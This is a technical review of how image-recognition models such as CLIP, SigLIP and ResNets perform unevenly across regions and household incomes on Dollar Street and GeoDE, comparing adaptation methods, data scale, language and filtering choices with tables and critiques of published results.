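The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. Richards and colleagues conclude that Dollar Street gaps "more than tripled" between the weakest models and the best, and their chart shows gaps of 5.4 and 19.1 points for the two. On GeoDE, they found no clear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and the gap.

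The ResNets, a design from 2015, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street. The best CLIP model's gap was 2.5 points larger, an increase of about a sixth. Most of the tripling therefore occurs among models weaker than the typical ResNet. The paper's discussion calls the weakest models the "earliest", but the chart orders models by accuracy, not by date. The 98 include small networks designed for phones, such as MobileNet-V3, that are newer than ResNet.

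A very weak model has a small gap because it fails everywhere, which is called a floor effect. Models that get nearly everything right also have small gaps, which is called a ceiling effect.

This is easy to see with odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose every model's odds of a correct answer are half as high for African pictures as for European ones. A model that scores 60% in Europe then has odds of 0.75 in Africa, which means an accuracy of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 42.9%. The table shows the same calculation for four invented models.

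| Accuracy in Europe | Accuracy in Africa | Regional gap | African error rate ÷ European error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 1.05 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 12.4 points | 1.18 |
| 60% | 42.9% | 17.1 points | 1.43 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points | 1.82 |

The gap in percentage points more than triples from the first row to the third, although the disadvantage in odds stays the same. The gap then halves in the last row, even though people in Africa see errors almost twice as often as people in Europe. The gap in points better shows how many extra pictures are misidentified, while the ratio of error rates better shows how much more often one group sees errors.

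The floor effect would also explain why GeoDE shows no trend. Its generous label matches put typical accuracies in the middle of the range, where the gap hardly changes as accuracy rises. In the invented example, the gap stays between 16 and 18 points as European accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. Richards and colleagues plot their models' regional accuracies but do not list them, so it is unclear how much of the gap's tripling on Dollar Street is a floor effect. They released their code, so other researchers could recalculate the results as odds.

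A region's relative disadvantage can also grow while the accuracy gap stays the same. In the tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues on GeoDE, an ImageNet classifier and CLIP had almost the same gap between Europe and Africa, but the ratio of African to European error rates was 1.24 for the classifier and 1.50 for CLIP. CLIP reduced errors by a larger proportion in Europe than in Africa. The odds of a correct answer in Africa were 72% of those in Europe for the classifier and 61% for CLIP.

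Income accounts for some of the gap on Dollar Street. An appendix to the 2024 paper compares Europe and Africa within two of the four income quartiles, using a smaller version of CLIP. Its accuracy was 51.9% in Europe and 45.2% in Africa in one quartile, and 61.1% and 52.5% in the other. These gaps of 7 to 9 points are about half of the best CLIP model's overall gap of 17.0 points. The comparison is rough, because the paper does not give the smaller model's overall gap and incomes can still differ within a quartile, but it suggests that both income and region matter. DeVries and colleagues did not make this comparison in 2019.

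### Better models and richer households

A result on household income from September 2026 has the same ambiguity. *STAMP* rates a classifier using only ImageNet pictures, by checking how consistent its answers are within a class:

STAMP score = 1 − (average difference for same-class pairs ÷ average difference for different-class pairs)

The "difference" is the squared distance between the lists of class percentages the model returns for two pictures. If the model returns similar percentages for two pictures of beagles and very different ones for a beagle and a bus, its score is close to 1.

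Across 27 ImageNet models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the income gap in points on Dollar Street. Its correlation with the relative gap, which adjusts for overall accuracy, was −0.38, so the better models had, if anything, slightly smaller relative gaps. The paper calls this second result not significant and the relative gap "stable", but the result only narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold, which for 27 models is a correlation of about 0.38 in either direction.

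Both trends can occur together. Between the first and third hypothetical models above, the gap in percentage points grows, while accuracy on African images rises from 53% to 71% of accuracy on European images.

*STAMP* is weaker evidence about whether newer designs favour the rich. Its 27 models range from ResNets to newer designs such as ConvNeXt and Swin Transformers, but the analysis orders them by score rather than release date.

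### Augmentation, larger models and more data

Richards and colleagues also looked for ways to narrow the regional gap. They started with five variants of ResNet-50 that other researchers had designed to handle unfamiliar pictures better. Most use augmentation, which means altering the training pictures. For example, AugMix blends several distorted copies of a picture, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another. The anti-aliased variant instead changes the network so that small shifts in a picture affect its output less.

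| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet accuracy | Average on robustness tests | GeoDE gap | Dollar Street gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 30.3% | 5.0 points | 15.2 points |
| Deep AugMix | 76.7% | 32.9% | 5.2 points | 13.5 points |
| Less reliance on texture | 76.7% | 31.1% | 4.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Anti-aliased | 77.4% | 30.1% | 5.5 points | 13.5 points |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 32.5% | 3.1 points | 14.2 points |
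| CutMix | 78.6% | 29.4% | 4.4 points | 16.1 points |

Only AugMix narrowed the gap on both datasets, but the Dollar Street differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. If roughly 4,000 of the matched pictures come from Africa and 3,500 from Europe, the sampling error on each gap is about ±2 points. Comparing models on the same pictures reduces that error somewhat, but the paper tests only one trained model per method.

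A ResNet-50 of this kind had done better than the standard version on the pictures that Gustafson and colleagues' annotators marked for texture, but its regional gap across all of Dollar Street was a point wider.

Larger models and more training data did not narrow the gap either. The team estimated how the gap changed with each extra 200 million training pictures and each extra 100 million weights. On average it grew, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. The largest training set held 2 billion pictures, a fiftieth of the 100 billion that Wang and colleagues used in 2025.

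More data may not help if the mix of pictures stays the same. To estimate that mix, the team matched pictures from LAION, a web collection used to train many of the CLIP models, to Dollar Street pictures with similar features. Almost 60% of the LAION pictures matched the "Western" group (Europe and the Americas), which supplies only 36% of Dollar Street's pictures. The method doesn't check where a picture was taken, so one of a wealthy home in Nairobi could easily count as Western.

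DINOv2, a mid-sized model that learns from pictures without labels, had a GeoDE gap of 2.5 points, the smallest of all 98 models. Richards and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection of training data helps, since software had chosen DINOv2's training pictures. But they do not report that anyone balanced those pictures by region, and DINOv2 still had a considerable gap on Dollar Street. Luck probably also contributed to its GeoDE result, since that was the smallest of 98 measured gaps.

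### Retraining the last layer

The clearest improvement came from last-layer retraining. The team started with a ViT, a widely used type of classifier, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They retrained its last layer on part of Dollar Street, going through the pictures five times.

Accuracy on the rest of Dollar Street rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. On 20 GeoDE classes that overlap with Dollar Street's, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0% and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, although the retrained model had not been trained on any GeoDE pictures.

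A ceiling effect cannot explain the narrower gap on Dollar Street. The paper gives only averages and gaps, but if Europe and Africa are equally far above and below the average, the original ViT scored about 32% in Europe and 15% in Africa. If the ratio between their odds of a correct answer had stayed the same, a model that scored 80% in Europe would have scored about 60% in Africa. That gap of 20 points is about four times the actual one. But the ratio of error rates hardly changed (1.25 before and 1.27 after), because errors fell by about 70% in both regions.

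It is harder to establish what the model learned. Before retraining, it scored 42 points lower on Dollar Street than on GeoDE, though both contain many of the same kinds of object. GeoDE's pictures are cleaner, but much of the difference probably arises because Dollar Street accepts only one name per topic. As in the fine-tuning by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, some of the gain from retraining may come from learning which names the test accepts, such as "medicine cabinet" for a packet of pills, and which it never uses.

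A second experiment, in which the team varied the number of training pictures, supports this explanation.

| Share of Dollar Street training pictures | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ViT) | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| 5% | 52.8% | 9.2 points | 71.5% | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 77.9% | 4.0 points |
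| 25% | 69.5% | 3.3 points | 75.8% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 73.5% | 3.1 points | 76.2% | 2.6 points |
| 100% | 76.9% | 1.8 points | 76.6% | 4.3 points |

With 5% of the training pictures, the model had already made 55% of the full gain on Dollar Street. If the team used the 21,536 pictures with an ImageNet match, 5% is at most about 1,100 pictures, or 11 per topic. Eleven pictures are probably too few to show how stoves vary around the world, but they may be enough for the model to learn which label counts as correct in the test. On GeoDE, accuracy stopped improving after 10%, so most of the extra pictures did little to help the model with other photographs.

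The gaps in the last row are 1.8 points on Dollar Street and 4.3 on GeoDE, but in the main experiment they were 5.5 and 1.6, even though both used all the training pictures. Swapping the two gap columns would bring the results within their margins of error, so one of the tables may have its columns mislabelled. If the GeoDE gap was 4.3 points, retraining barely narrowed it.

The Dollar Street scores may also be too high. The paper does not specify whether the team kept each household's pictures together when it split the collection. Some topics, such as "stove" and "hob", can share a picture.

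The 11.5-point gain on GeoDE does not have that problem, but it may still come partly from the retrained model choosing among fewer likely names. A simple control would have been to block the original ViT, without retraining it, from giving any ImageNet name that Dollar Street never uses. Any further gain from retraining would have to come from something other than the shorter list of names.

An appendix to the 2024 paper describes a better test of whether region matters. The team fine-tuned the same type of ViT on several same-sized sets of Dollar Street pictures, with the Western share rising in steps from 50% to 100%. The gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled over that range. Every model could learn Dollar Street's labels, so label learning alone is unlikely to explain that increase.

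This is good evidence that the origin of training pictures affects the regional gap, although the sets probably also differed in household income. "Western" here includes Latin America and Haiti, which supply about 42% of Dollar Street's pictures from Europe and the Americas, according to Gaviria Rojas and colleagues' country counts. Colombia alone supplies more than the United States. A training set drawn only from Europe and North America might well have widened the gap further.

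## Adapting models without labelled regional pictures

Labelled regional pictures narrow the gap, but someone has to take and label them. Unlabelled pictures cost much less, and a language model can describe another country's stoves and roofs at almost no cost. In 2018 Google set the harder task of building models that would work in other regions after training only on a collection drawn mostly from North America and Europe.

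### Google's Inclusive Images Competition

*Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (Doshi, 2018) describes a contest in which entrants trained a model on Open Images, then used it to label photographs that volunteers around the world had taken of their surroundings. The two test sets each had their own undisclosed mix of countries. VentureBeat (2018) reports that they held 32,000 and 100,000 pictures, and the second set decided the ranking.

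The winners' paper, *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift* (Ostyakov and Nikolenko, 2019), lists the contest's main rules. Google banned pretrained models, outside pictures and location data, and entrants had to submit their finished model before the second test set was released. The ban on pretrained models excluded ImageNet weights, so the contest did not test ImageNet pretraining.

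Each picture could have several of 7,178 labels. Google scored the answers with a measure that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight:

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

A model with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.44. With the two figures swapped, it scores 0.33.

Google also gave entrants the correct labels for 1,000 pictures from the first test set. Ostyakov and Nikolenko trained six network designs on 1.7 million Open Images pictures, then retrained the last layer on those 1,000. For each row below, they averaged the predictions of several models and calculated the F2 score of the combined predictions:

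| Pictures used to retrain the last layer | Open Images | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.336 | 0.248 |
| The 1,000 labelled pictures | 0.358 | 0.573 | 0.382 |
| An even mix of those and Open Images | 0.715 | 0.550 | 0.347 |
| Winning combination of models | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.392 |

The winning entry in a contest about managing without regional data relied on 1,000 labelled pictures from the new distribution. The rules allowed this, and it worked partly because the two test sets had similar mixes of countries, which the winners suspect was unintentional. Combining models mattered less, since their best single network scored 0.361 and would have placed fourth on its own.

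The third row looks like a good compromise for a developer with users in both places. But its Open Images score is probably too high, because the team used the same held-back pictures for retraining and scoring.

Ostyakov and Nikolenko found few objects that looked different in the new pictures. They attribute most of the lost accuracy to how often each label occurred. Labelling habits probably mattered too, since Google used different processes to label the volunteers' photographs and Open Images. In the winners' examples, one picture of public transport has the label "Vehicle" and another lacks it. The fall from 0.741 to 0.248 therefore reflects more than a regional gap, and some of the recovery may come from learning how Google labelled the test pictures.

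Other entrants relied on more familiar techniques. According to *Inclusive images challenge*, a phun.me blog post by the entrant who came 24th, the runner-up combined three network designs and used altered copies of the pictures in both training and testing. MIT Technology Review reports that only one of the top five approaches recognised an Indian bride. Five days after presenting the results, Google began publishing more diverse pictures itself. *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended* (Batra and Barnes, 2018) describes them as a new branch of Open Images.

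### Aligning features from two regions

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled pictures from one region and unlabelled pictures from another. Many of its methods try to make the features of the two sets overlap, so that a final layer trained on one set also works on the other. One of the best known is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. To adapt a model from the United States to Asia, it works as follows:

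1. A pretrained network turns labelled American pictures and unlabelled Asian pictures into features.
2. A final layer learns to name the American pictures from their features.
3. A second small network, the discriminator, receives the same features and learns to guess which region each picture came from.
4. Training adjusts the feature layers to make the discriminator guess worse, while the final layer must still name the American pictures correctly.
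5. When the discriminator can do little better than chance, the final layer is ready for use on Asian pictures.

Kalluri and colleagues tested DANN and seven other methods on GeoNet, each starting from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights. Viraj Prabhu and colleagues had run a similar test in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, using 58 classes from Dollar Street and 68 from GeoYFCC. The table gives top-1 accuracy in the target region; the figures in the last two rows are averaged over classes.

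| Pictures | Labelled region → target region | No adaptation | DANN | Best method | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoNet objects | US → Asia | 37.0% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 60.4% |
| GeoNet objects | Asia → US | 40.4% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 56.4% |
| GeoNet scenes | US → Asia | 36.3% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 49.6% |
| GeoNet scenes | Asia → US | 21.0% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 56.4% |
| Dollar Street | North America and Europe → Africa, Asia and South America | 54.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 67.7% |
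| GeoYFCC | North America → Asia, Australia and South America | 42.9% | 42.6% | 45.2% | 56.8% |

On GeoNet, all eight methods did worse than no adaptation in all four rows, and 32 losses out of 32 are hard to attribute to chance. Kalluri and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommend, and better tuning might have avoided some of the losses. But the same methods bring large gains on DomainNet, where the two sets differ in style, as photographs and drawings do.

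GeoNet represents the Global South only roughly. Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* that about 43% of the Asian object pictures come from Japan and China, and that the ten most common "Asian" countries in that test set include Kenya and Tanzania. Kalluri and colleagues also collected 8,358 African scenes but did not try to adapt a model to them. The American-trained model classified 32.2% of these scenes correctly and the Asian-trained model 26.8%, so training on Asian pictures did not make up for the lack of African ones.

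### Why alignment can lower accuracy

Suppose 90 of every 100 American pictures show stadiums and 10 show railway stations, while in Asia the proportions are reversed. A final layer that labels every American picture correctly will output "stadium" for 90 of every 100. If the Asian features are perfectly aligned, they have the same distribution as the American ones, so the final layer also outputs "stadium" for 90 of every 100 Asian pictures. Only 10 of those 100 show a stadium, so at least 80 of the labels must be wrong. Without alignment, the same model might have labelled them all correctly.

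Features never align perfectly in practice, so the harm is smaller. On GeoNet's American-to-Asian tests, DANN lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for objects and 6.7 for scenes.

Balancing the classes in the labelled set, as Prabhu and colleagues did, does not remove the problem, because a developer cannot balance the unlabelled set without knowing what its pictures show. DANN's gain on Dollar Street was 0.1 points, well within the variation between repeated runs.

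The discriminator can use anything that distinguishes the regions, including backgrounds such as walls, floors and vegetation, so training pushes the feature layers to discard these details. That may help a model recognise a toothbrush outside a bathroom, but it needs the walls and floor to recognise a kitchen. DANN also does not ensure that Asian kitchens end up near American kitchens. The discriminator would be just as unable to tell the regions apart if Asian kitchens overlapped with American art studios, and the unadapted GeoNet model did mistake one Asian kitchen for an art studio.

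Kalluri and colleagues found that mausoleums, assembly lines and kitchens were among the scenes where accuracy dropped most between the US and Asia. The pattern stayed mostly the same after adaptation with CDAN, a method related to DANN.

Alignment did no better across incomes. *Classification for everyone* tried a variant of DANN on Dollar Street, with homes with incomes above $600 a month as the labelled set and poorer homes as the target. A model trained on the richer homes had a top-5 accuracy of 63.4% on the poorer ones, against 74.4% for one trained on the poorer homes. The paper reports that alignment did worse than expected and suggests that the two sets were too different.

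### Self-training and captions

Self-training was the best method in the last two rows of the table. The model predicts a label for each unlabelled picture, and the software keeps the predictions that have at least 90% confidence. It then trains the model on those predictions as if they were correct labels, while balancing the classes. This method does not involve matching the two regions' features.

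This raised accuracy by 4.1 points on Dollar Street and 2.3 on GeoYFCC. Some of the gain may have come from a modified final layer rather than the unlabelled pictures, because Prabhu and colleagues gave that layer to the self-trained model but not to the unadapted one. Self-training can also reinforce a model's mistakes, for example if the model is 95% confident that Nepalese soap is food.

Sheng, Wang and Liang (2023), in *Self-training solutions for the ICCV 2023 GeoNet Challenge*, used the same idea to win one of three contests based on GeoNet. In that contest, some classes occurred in only one region, and the model had to flag unfamiliar ones as unknown. Their entry scored 74.6% on a measure that combines accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar classes, while the best method that Kalluri and colleagues tried had scored 51.8%. Sheng and colleagues also used a newer network, the Swin Transformer,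 so the whole improvement can't be attributed to self-training.

Photographs from the web often come with text. *Tell, Don't Show!* (2024) uses captions and tags from both regions during training, though the trained model needs only the picture. This raised average accuracy over GeoNet's four object and scene tests from 46.5% to 60.2%, about 10 points above the best method that used pictures alone.

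That is by far the largest gain without regional labels, but the text is close to being a label itself. Kalluri and colleagues had found most of their Asian scenes by searching Flickr for pictures whose tags matched a class name, and used the match as the training label, so the tags that helped the model often contained the correct class name. A developer could still use the text that accompanies web pictures, but this would not work for uncaptioned photographs from homes in Lagos.

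### Describing objects country by country

Users can adapt a vision-language model without any new pictures by rewriting the class names. Buettner and colleagues tried this with CLIP on 23,114 Dollar Street pictures in 95 classes. They first added the country, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi". They then asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, what each object looks like in each country. For toilets in Nepal, its answers included "squatting style".

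CLIP compares the picture with each description separately, and the class score is the average:

score of a class = (match with description 1 + … + match with description n) ÷ n

One description that doesn't fit therefore need not rule out the right class. These are the results for one mid-sized version of CLIP, averaged over classes:

| Text given to CLIP | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
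| Class name only | 64.3% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% |
| General descriptions, no country | 64.2% | 48.8% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Class name and country | 63.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Country and country-specific descriptions | 65.5% | 50.8% | 56.0% | 59.7% |

Africa gained the most, at 3.9 points, but general descriptions alone gave 1.9 of those points. In Asia, the country-specific text did no better than the general descriptions. The gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 17.4 points to 14.7. Two other versions of CLIP gained 1.6 and 5.0 points in Africa.

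These gains are better evidence than Nwatu and colleagues' results that CLIP has some useful knowledge of how objects differ between countries. In their searches, adding country names may simply have moved pictures of poor homes up every ranking. That cannot happen here, because all 95 candidate phrases for a picture name the same country.

GPT-3's descriptions can also be stereotypes. Its descriptions of homes mention mud for 16 of 18 African countries and balconies for only two. These descriptions may help CLIP recognise a village house but make a block of flats in Nairobi harder to recognise.

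In a second experiment, Buettner and colleagues used 16 labelled European pictures per class. They left CLIP itself unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a few lists of numbers that replace the words "a photo of a" in front of every class name. To stop the prompt from fitting only European objects, they added a penalty for straying from the descriptions of 49 countries outside Europe:

loss = error on European pictures + 4 × (1 − average similarity to the other countries' descriptions)

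With the penalty, accuracy on African pictures reached 57.2%, 10.3 points above CLIP with class names only. An ordinary soft prompt without the penalty reached 53.9%, so 7.0 of those points came from the European pictures, perhaps because they taught CLIP how Dollar Street uses its labels. The method beat the best existing soft-prompt method in each region, by 2.8 points in Africa, 1.2 in Asia and 1.6 in the Americas. The accuracy gap between high- and low-income homes hardly changed, at 26.5 points compared with 26.8 for the ordinary soft prompt.

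Some more recent work has changed the wording in other ways. The 2025 *Culture Affordance Atlas*, for example, describes what an object is used for. Other work has looked for a better model to start from. A version of the *STAMP* score was slightly better than ImageNet accuracy at predicting how models would rank on Dollar Street, with a correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.90. Its correlation was lower for low-income homes (0.78) than for high-income ones (0.87).

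### How many labelled pictures the methods replace

On Dollar Street, self-training closed 31% of the gap between the unadapted model and the one trained on target labels, and on GeoYFCC it closed 17%. These shares may understate the benefit of self-training, because the model trained on target labels had about 7,000 labelled Dollar Street pictures, while the unadapted one had about 2,600. The larger training set would give it some lead even if region made no difference.

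In GeoNet's object test, the model trained on Asian pictures was 23 points more accurate on Asian objects than the model trained on American ones, even though it had fewer than half as many labelled pictures. None of the eight adaptation methods narrowed that gap.

Buettner and colleagues compared their soft prompts with ordinary ones trained on a few labelled pictures from the target regions. On Dollar Street, training on 16 European pictures per class plus the descriptions worked better than training on 12 target pictures per class, or 1,140 in all. Without the descriptions, training on the European pictures worked better than training on only eight target pictures per class. Adding the descriptions therefore helped roughly as much as adding four labelled target pictures per class, or 380 in total, which would cost about $330 at GeoDE's price of $0.87 each. On GeoNet, the same method worked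 better than training on four target pictures per class.

Descriptions are therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who cannot get any pictures from the region. A developer with about $1,000 could buy the 1,140 labelled pictures and use the descriptions as well.

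## Models trained on billions of web images

Descriptions and soft prompts leave the underlying model unchanged. A developer can instead start from a model trained on thousands of times as many pictures as ImageNet contains. Such models make far fewer mistakes than CLIP on clean photographs of everyday objects, but they still do much worse on pictures from poor homes than on those from rich homes.

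*DataComp* (2023) reports that its models, trained on web pictures and captions, had more even accuracy across Dollar Street's groups than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but still did worse than a model fine-tuned on Dollar Street. Richards and colleagues found no sign that larger training sets narrowed the accuracy gap between regions, though the largest set they tested had 2 billion pictures.

### From 1 billion pairs to 100 billion

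Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 100 billion image–text pairs from the public web. They removed harmful pictures, personal information and copies of the test pictures, but kept every language and did not filter for quality. They also drew two smaller random samples from the collection, of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs.

The researchers trained three sizes of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that learns to judge whether a picture and a text belong together, on each collection. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smallest collection went through it 100 times and those trained on the largest went through it once. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computing, and any difference between them should come from the variety of the pictures.

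The researchers tested what they call cultural diversity in two ways. In the zero-shot tests, the model names a household object or a landmark. In the ten-shot tests, a simple classifier is trained on the model's features for about ten pictures from each country or region, then predicts where other pictures come from. A model can do well on the ten-shot tests without being able to name anything in the pictures.

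The table shows accuracy, converted from the error rates in the paper. The first three columns of figures are for the largest model, and the last shows the average change across all three model sizes.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion | Average gain from 10 to 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% | 0.7 points |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture, zero-shot | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% | −0.1 |
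| Dollar Street objects, zero-shot | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 0.2 |
| GeoDE objects, zero-shot | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 0.2 |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% | 1.2 |
| Country of a Dollar Street picture, ten-shot | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% | 5.0 |
| Country of a GeoDE picture, ten-shot | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| Region of a GeoDE picture, ten-shot | 45.4% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 3.3 |

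Wang and colleagues conclude that increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs hardly helps on Western benchmarks but brings significant gains in cultural diversity. Their conclusion holds for guessing locations and, to a lesser extent, for landmarks, where all 12 results improved. For household objects, four of the six results improved and two got worse, and the average gain was smaller than on ImageNet.

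The paper's introduction illustrates the benefit with the mid-sized model, whose accuracy at guessing the country of Dollar Street photos rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. But the same model's accuracy at naming the objects fell from 51.9% to 51.0%.

The extra information about place might still help a developer who retrains the last layer on local pictures, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### The gaps that remained

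The income gap on Dollar Street barely changed as the training set grew. When trained on 100 billion pairs, the largest model correctly identified 34.1% of objects in the poorest quarter of homes and 66.1% in the richest, a gap of 32.0 points, compared with 32.2 when trained on 1 billion. From 10 to 100 billion pairs, the gap narrowed slightly for two model sizes and widened for the third. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 1,080 pictures per income group. That would give each gap a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so these changes are too small to mean much.

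Progress is clearer on GeoDE, where the largest model scored 93.6% on African pictures and 96.3% on European ones. The gap is 2.7 points, down from 7.1 for the CLIP model that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, but the African error rate is now 1.7 times the European one, up from 1.5. For someone photographing an object in Lagos, the fall in errors on African pictures from 21% to 6% probably matters more than that ratio.

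Dollar Street's labels lower models' scores, because even a model that wasn't trained on ImageNet is scored against the ImageNet names that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues chose. Wang and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the accuracy models would reach with unlimited computing power. For their largest model, the curves level off at an error rate of about 44% on Dollar Street with all three collections.

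Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ViT on Dollar Street. The retrained model scored 76.8%, about 24 points more than the model trained on 100 billion image-text pairs, partly because it had learned which names the test accepts.

### Keeping only English captions

Many developers discard every image-caption pair whose caption is not in English. The discarded pictures often come from different places than those with English captions, as Basu and colleagues found for South America.

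*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much performance models lose when trained only on English image-caption pairs. The researchers trained small SigLIP models on English pairs only, on pairs in all languages, and on those same multilingual pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion examples, and the researchers trained three models per version to measure how much results varied by chance.

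| Zero-shot test | English pairs only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

The English-only model, which a developer would have chosen based on ImageNet results alone, misidentified Iran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Canada and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

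The gains on household objects are small. With the original captions, the gain on Dollar Street is 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. Translation probably helps because the test uses English class names, so a model that learned what a Brazilian stove looks like from Portuguese captions still has to connect it with the word "stove".

The effect on poor homes was larger than the average. The English-only model scored 29.9% in the poorest group and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide captions, the gap was 27.4 points. Pouget and colleagues also found that accuracy fell for pictures from North America and Europe, so part of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy in rich homes.

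Finishing the training on English pairs avoided most of the loss on ImageNet. A model trained on translated worldwide pairs for five-sixths of the time, then on English pairs for the rest, scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model. It scored 45.9% on landmarks, keeping about 2 of the 5.6 points gained from worldwide data. A developer who already has a worldwide model can add the English stage for less than a twelfth of the cost of training from scratch.

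More text in a region's languages does not necessarily improve recognition of its household goods either. Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8% of the 100-billion-pair collection. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1% and retrained their mid-sized model. Its average accuracy at matching pictures with captions in these languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, but its accuracy fell from 51.0% to 50.8% on Dollar Street and from 93.5% to 92.5% on GeoDE's African pictures.

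### Filtering for quality

Web captions are often wrong or unrelated to the picture, so developers also filter them. A common method uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. This can pass on CLIP's weaknesses to the new model. If CLIP does not recognise a charpai, it may give a correct caption a low score, and the filter then removes a pair that could have taught the new model to recognise one.

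To test the effect, Wang and colleagues compared three collections of 5 billion image-text pairs. The first was a random sample of English pairs. For the second, they used CLIP to select English pairs. For the third, they selected pairs with their own model, which they had trained on web data to judge whether image and text matched. The table gives the accuracy of mid-sized models after training on 30 billion examples.

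| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Filter trained on web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Dollar Street objects, zero-shot | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| GeoDE objects, zero-shot | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Country of a Dollar Street picture, ten-shot | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter slightly improved the ImageNet score and lowered all the others. A developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet score would have picked the one that did worst on Dollar Street.

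Wang and colleagues' second filter raised Dollar Street accuracy by 2.3 points, although they conclude that filtering harms cultural diversity. The same filter cut landmark accuracy almost in half, perhaps because it removed captions made up mostly of proper names, though they do not explain the drop. Filters evidently differ a lot in what they discard, and a single "cultural diversity" score would hide those differences.

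The random English sample also gives a rough check on the harm from English-only training. A model trained on it correctly named 50.6% of Dollar Street's objects, compared with 51.0% for a model of the same size trained on 100 billion pairs in all languages, even though the English model processed less than a third as many examples. The all-language model identified the country much more often, 41.7% of the time, against 27.5% for the English model. Dropping other languages therefore clearly removes information about places, but there is weaker evidence that it makes models worse at naming household goods.

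### SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2

Two model families from 2025 were trained on captions from around the world. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) draws 90% of its training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, following the advice in *No Filter*. The table compares three sizes of SigLIP 2 with the original SigLIP models of the same size and image resolution.

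| Model size | Dollar Street, SigLIP → SigLIP 2 | GeoDE | Landmarks | Income gap on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights | 50.3% → 54.2% | 92.8% → 93.3% | 47.7% → 52.5% | 30.2 → 29.7 points |
| 303 million | 52.1% → 55.2% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 56.7% → 64.5% | 32.0 → 31.1 |
| 400 million | 55.1% → 55.4% | 94.7% → 94.8% | 74.1% → 65.6% | 30.5 → 29.7 |

The two smaller models gained 3 to 4 points on household objects. The third hardly improved on household objects and lost 8.5 points on landmarks, contrary to the paper's general statement that SigLIP 2 does consistently better. The largest SigLIP 2 model, with a billion weights, reached 57.2% on Dollar Street and 95.7% on GeoDE. Its income gap was still 28.3 points. Tschannen and colleagues describe the benefits by income and region as very minor or absent.

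SigLIP 2's modest gains may come from changes other than the added languages. It was also trained to write captions, locate objects and fill in hidden parts of pictures, and its smallest models received extra training on examples that a larger model had helped to select. An older multilingual SigLIP without those additions, with about 400 million weights, did slightly worse than the English-trained SigLIP in the table's last row, scoring 54.2% on Dollar Street with an income gap of 31.6 points.

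Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, went further and kept captions in more than 300 languages. They made a list of concepts for each language from sources such as Wikipedia, counted how many captions mentioned each concept, and limited the most common ones:

chance of keeping a caption = threshold ÷ number of captions mentioning the concept, up to a maximum of 1

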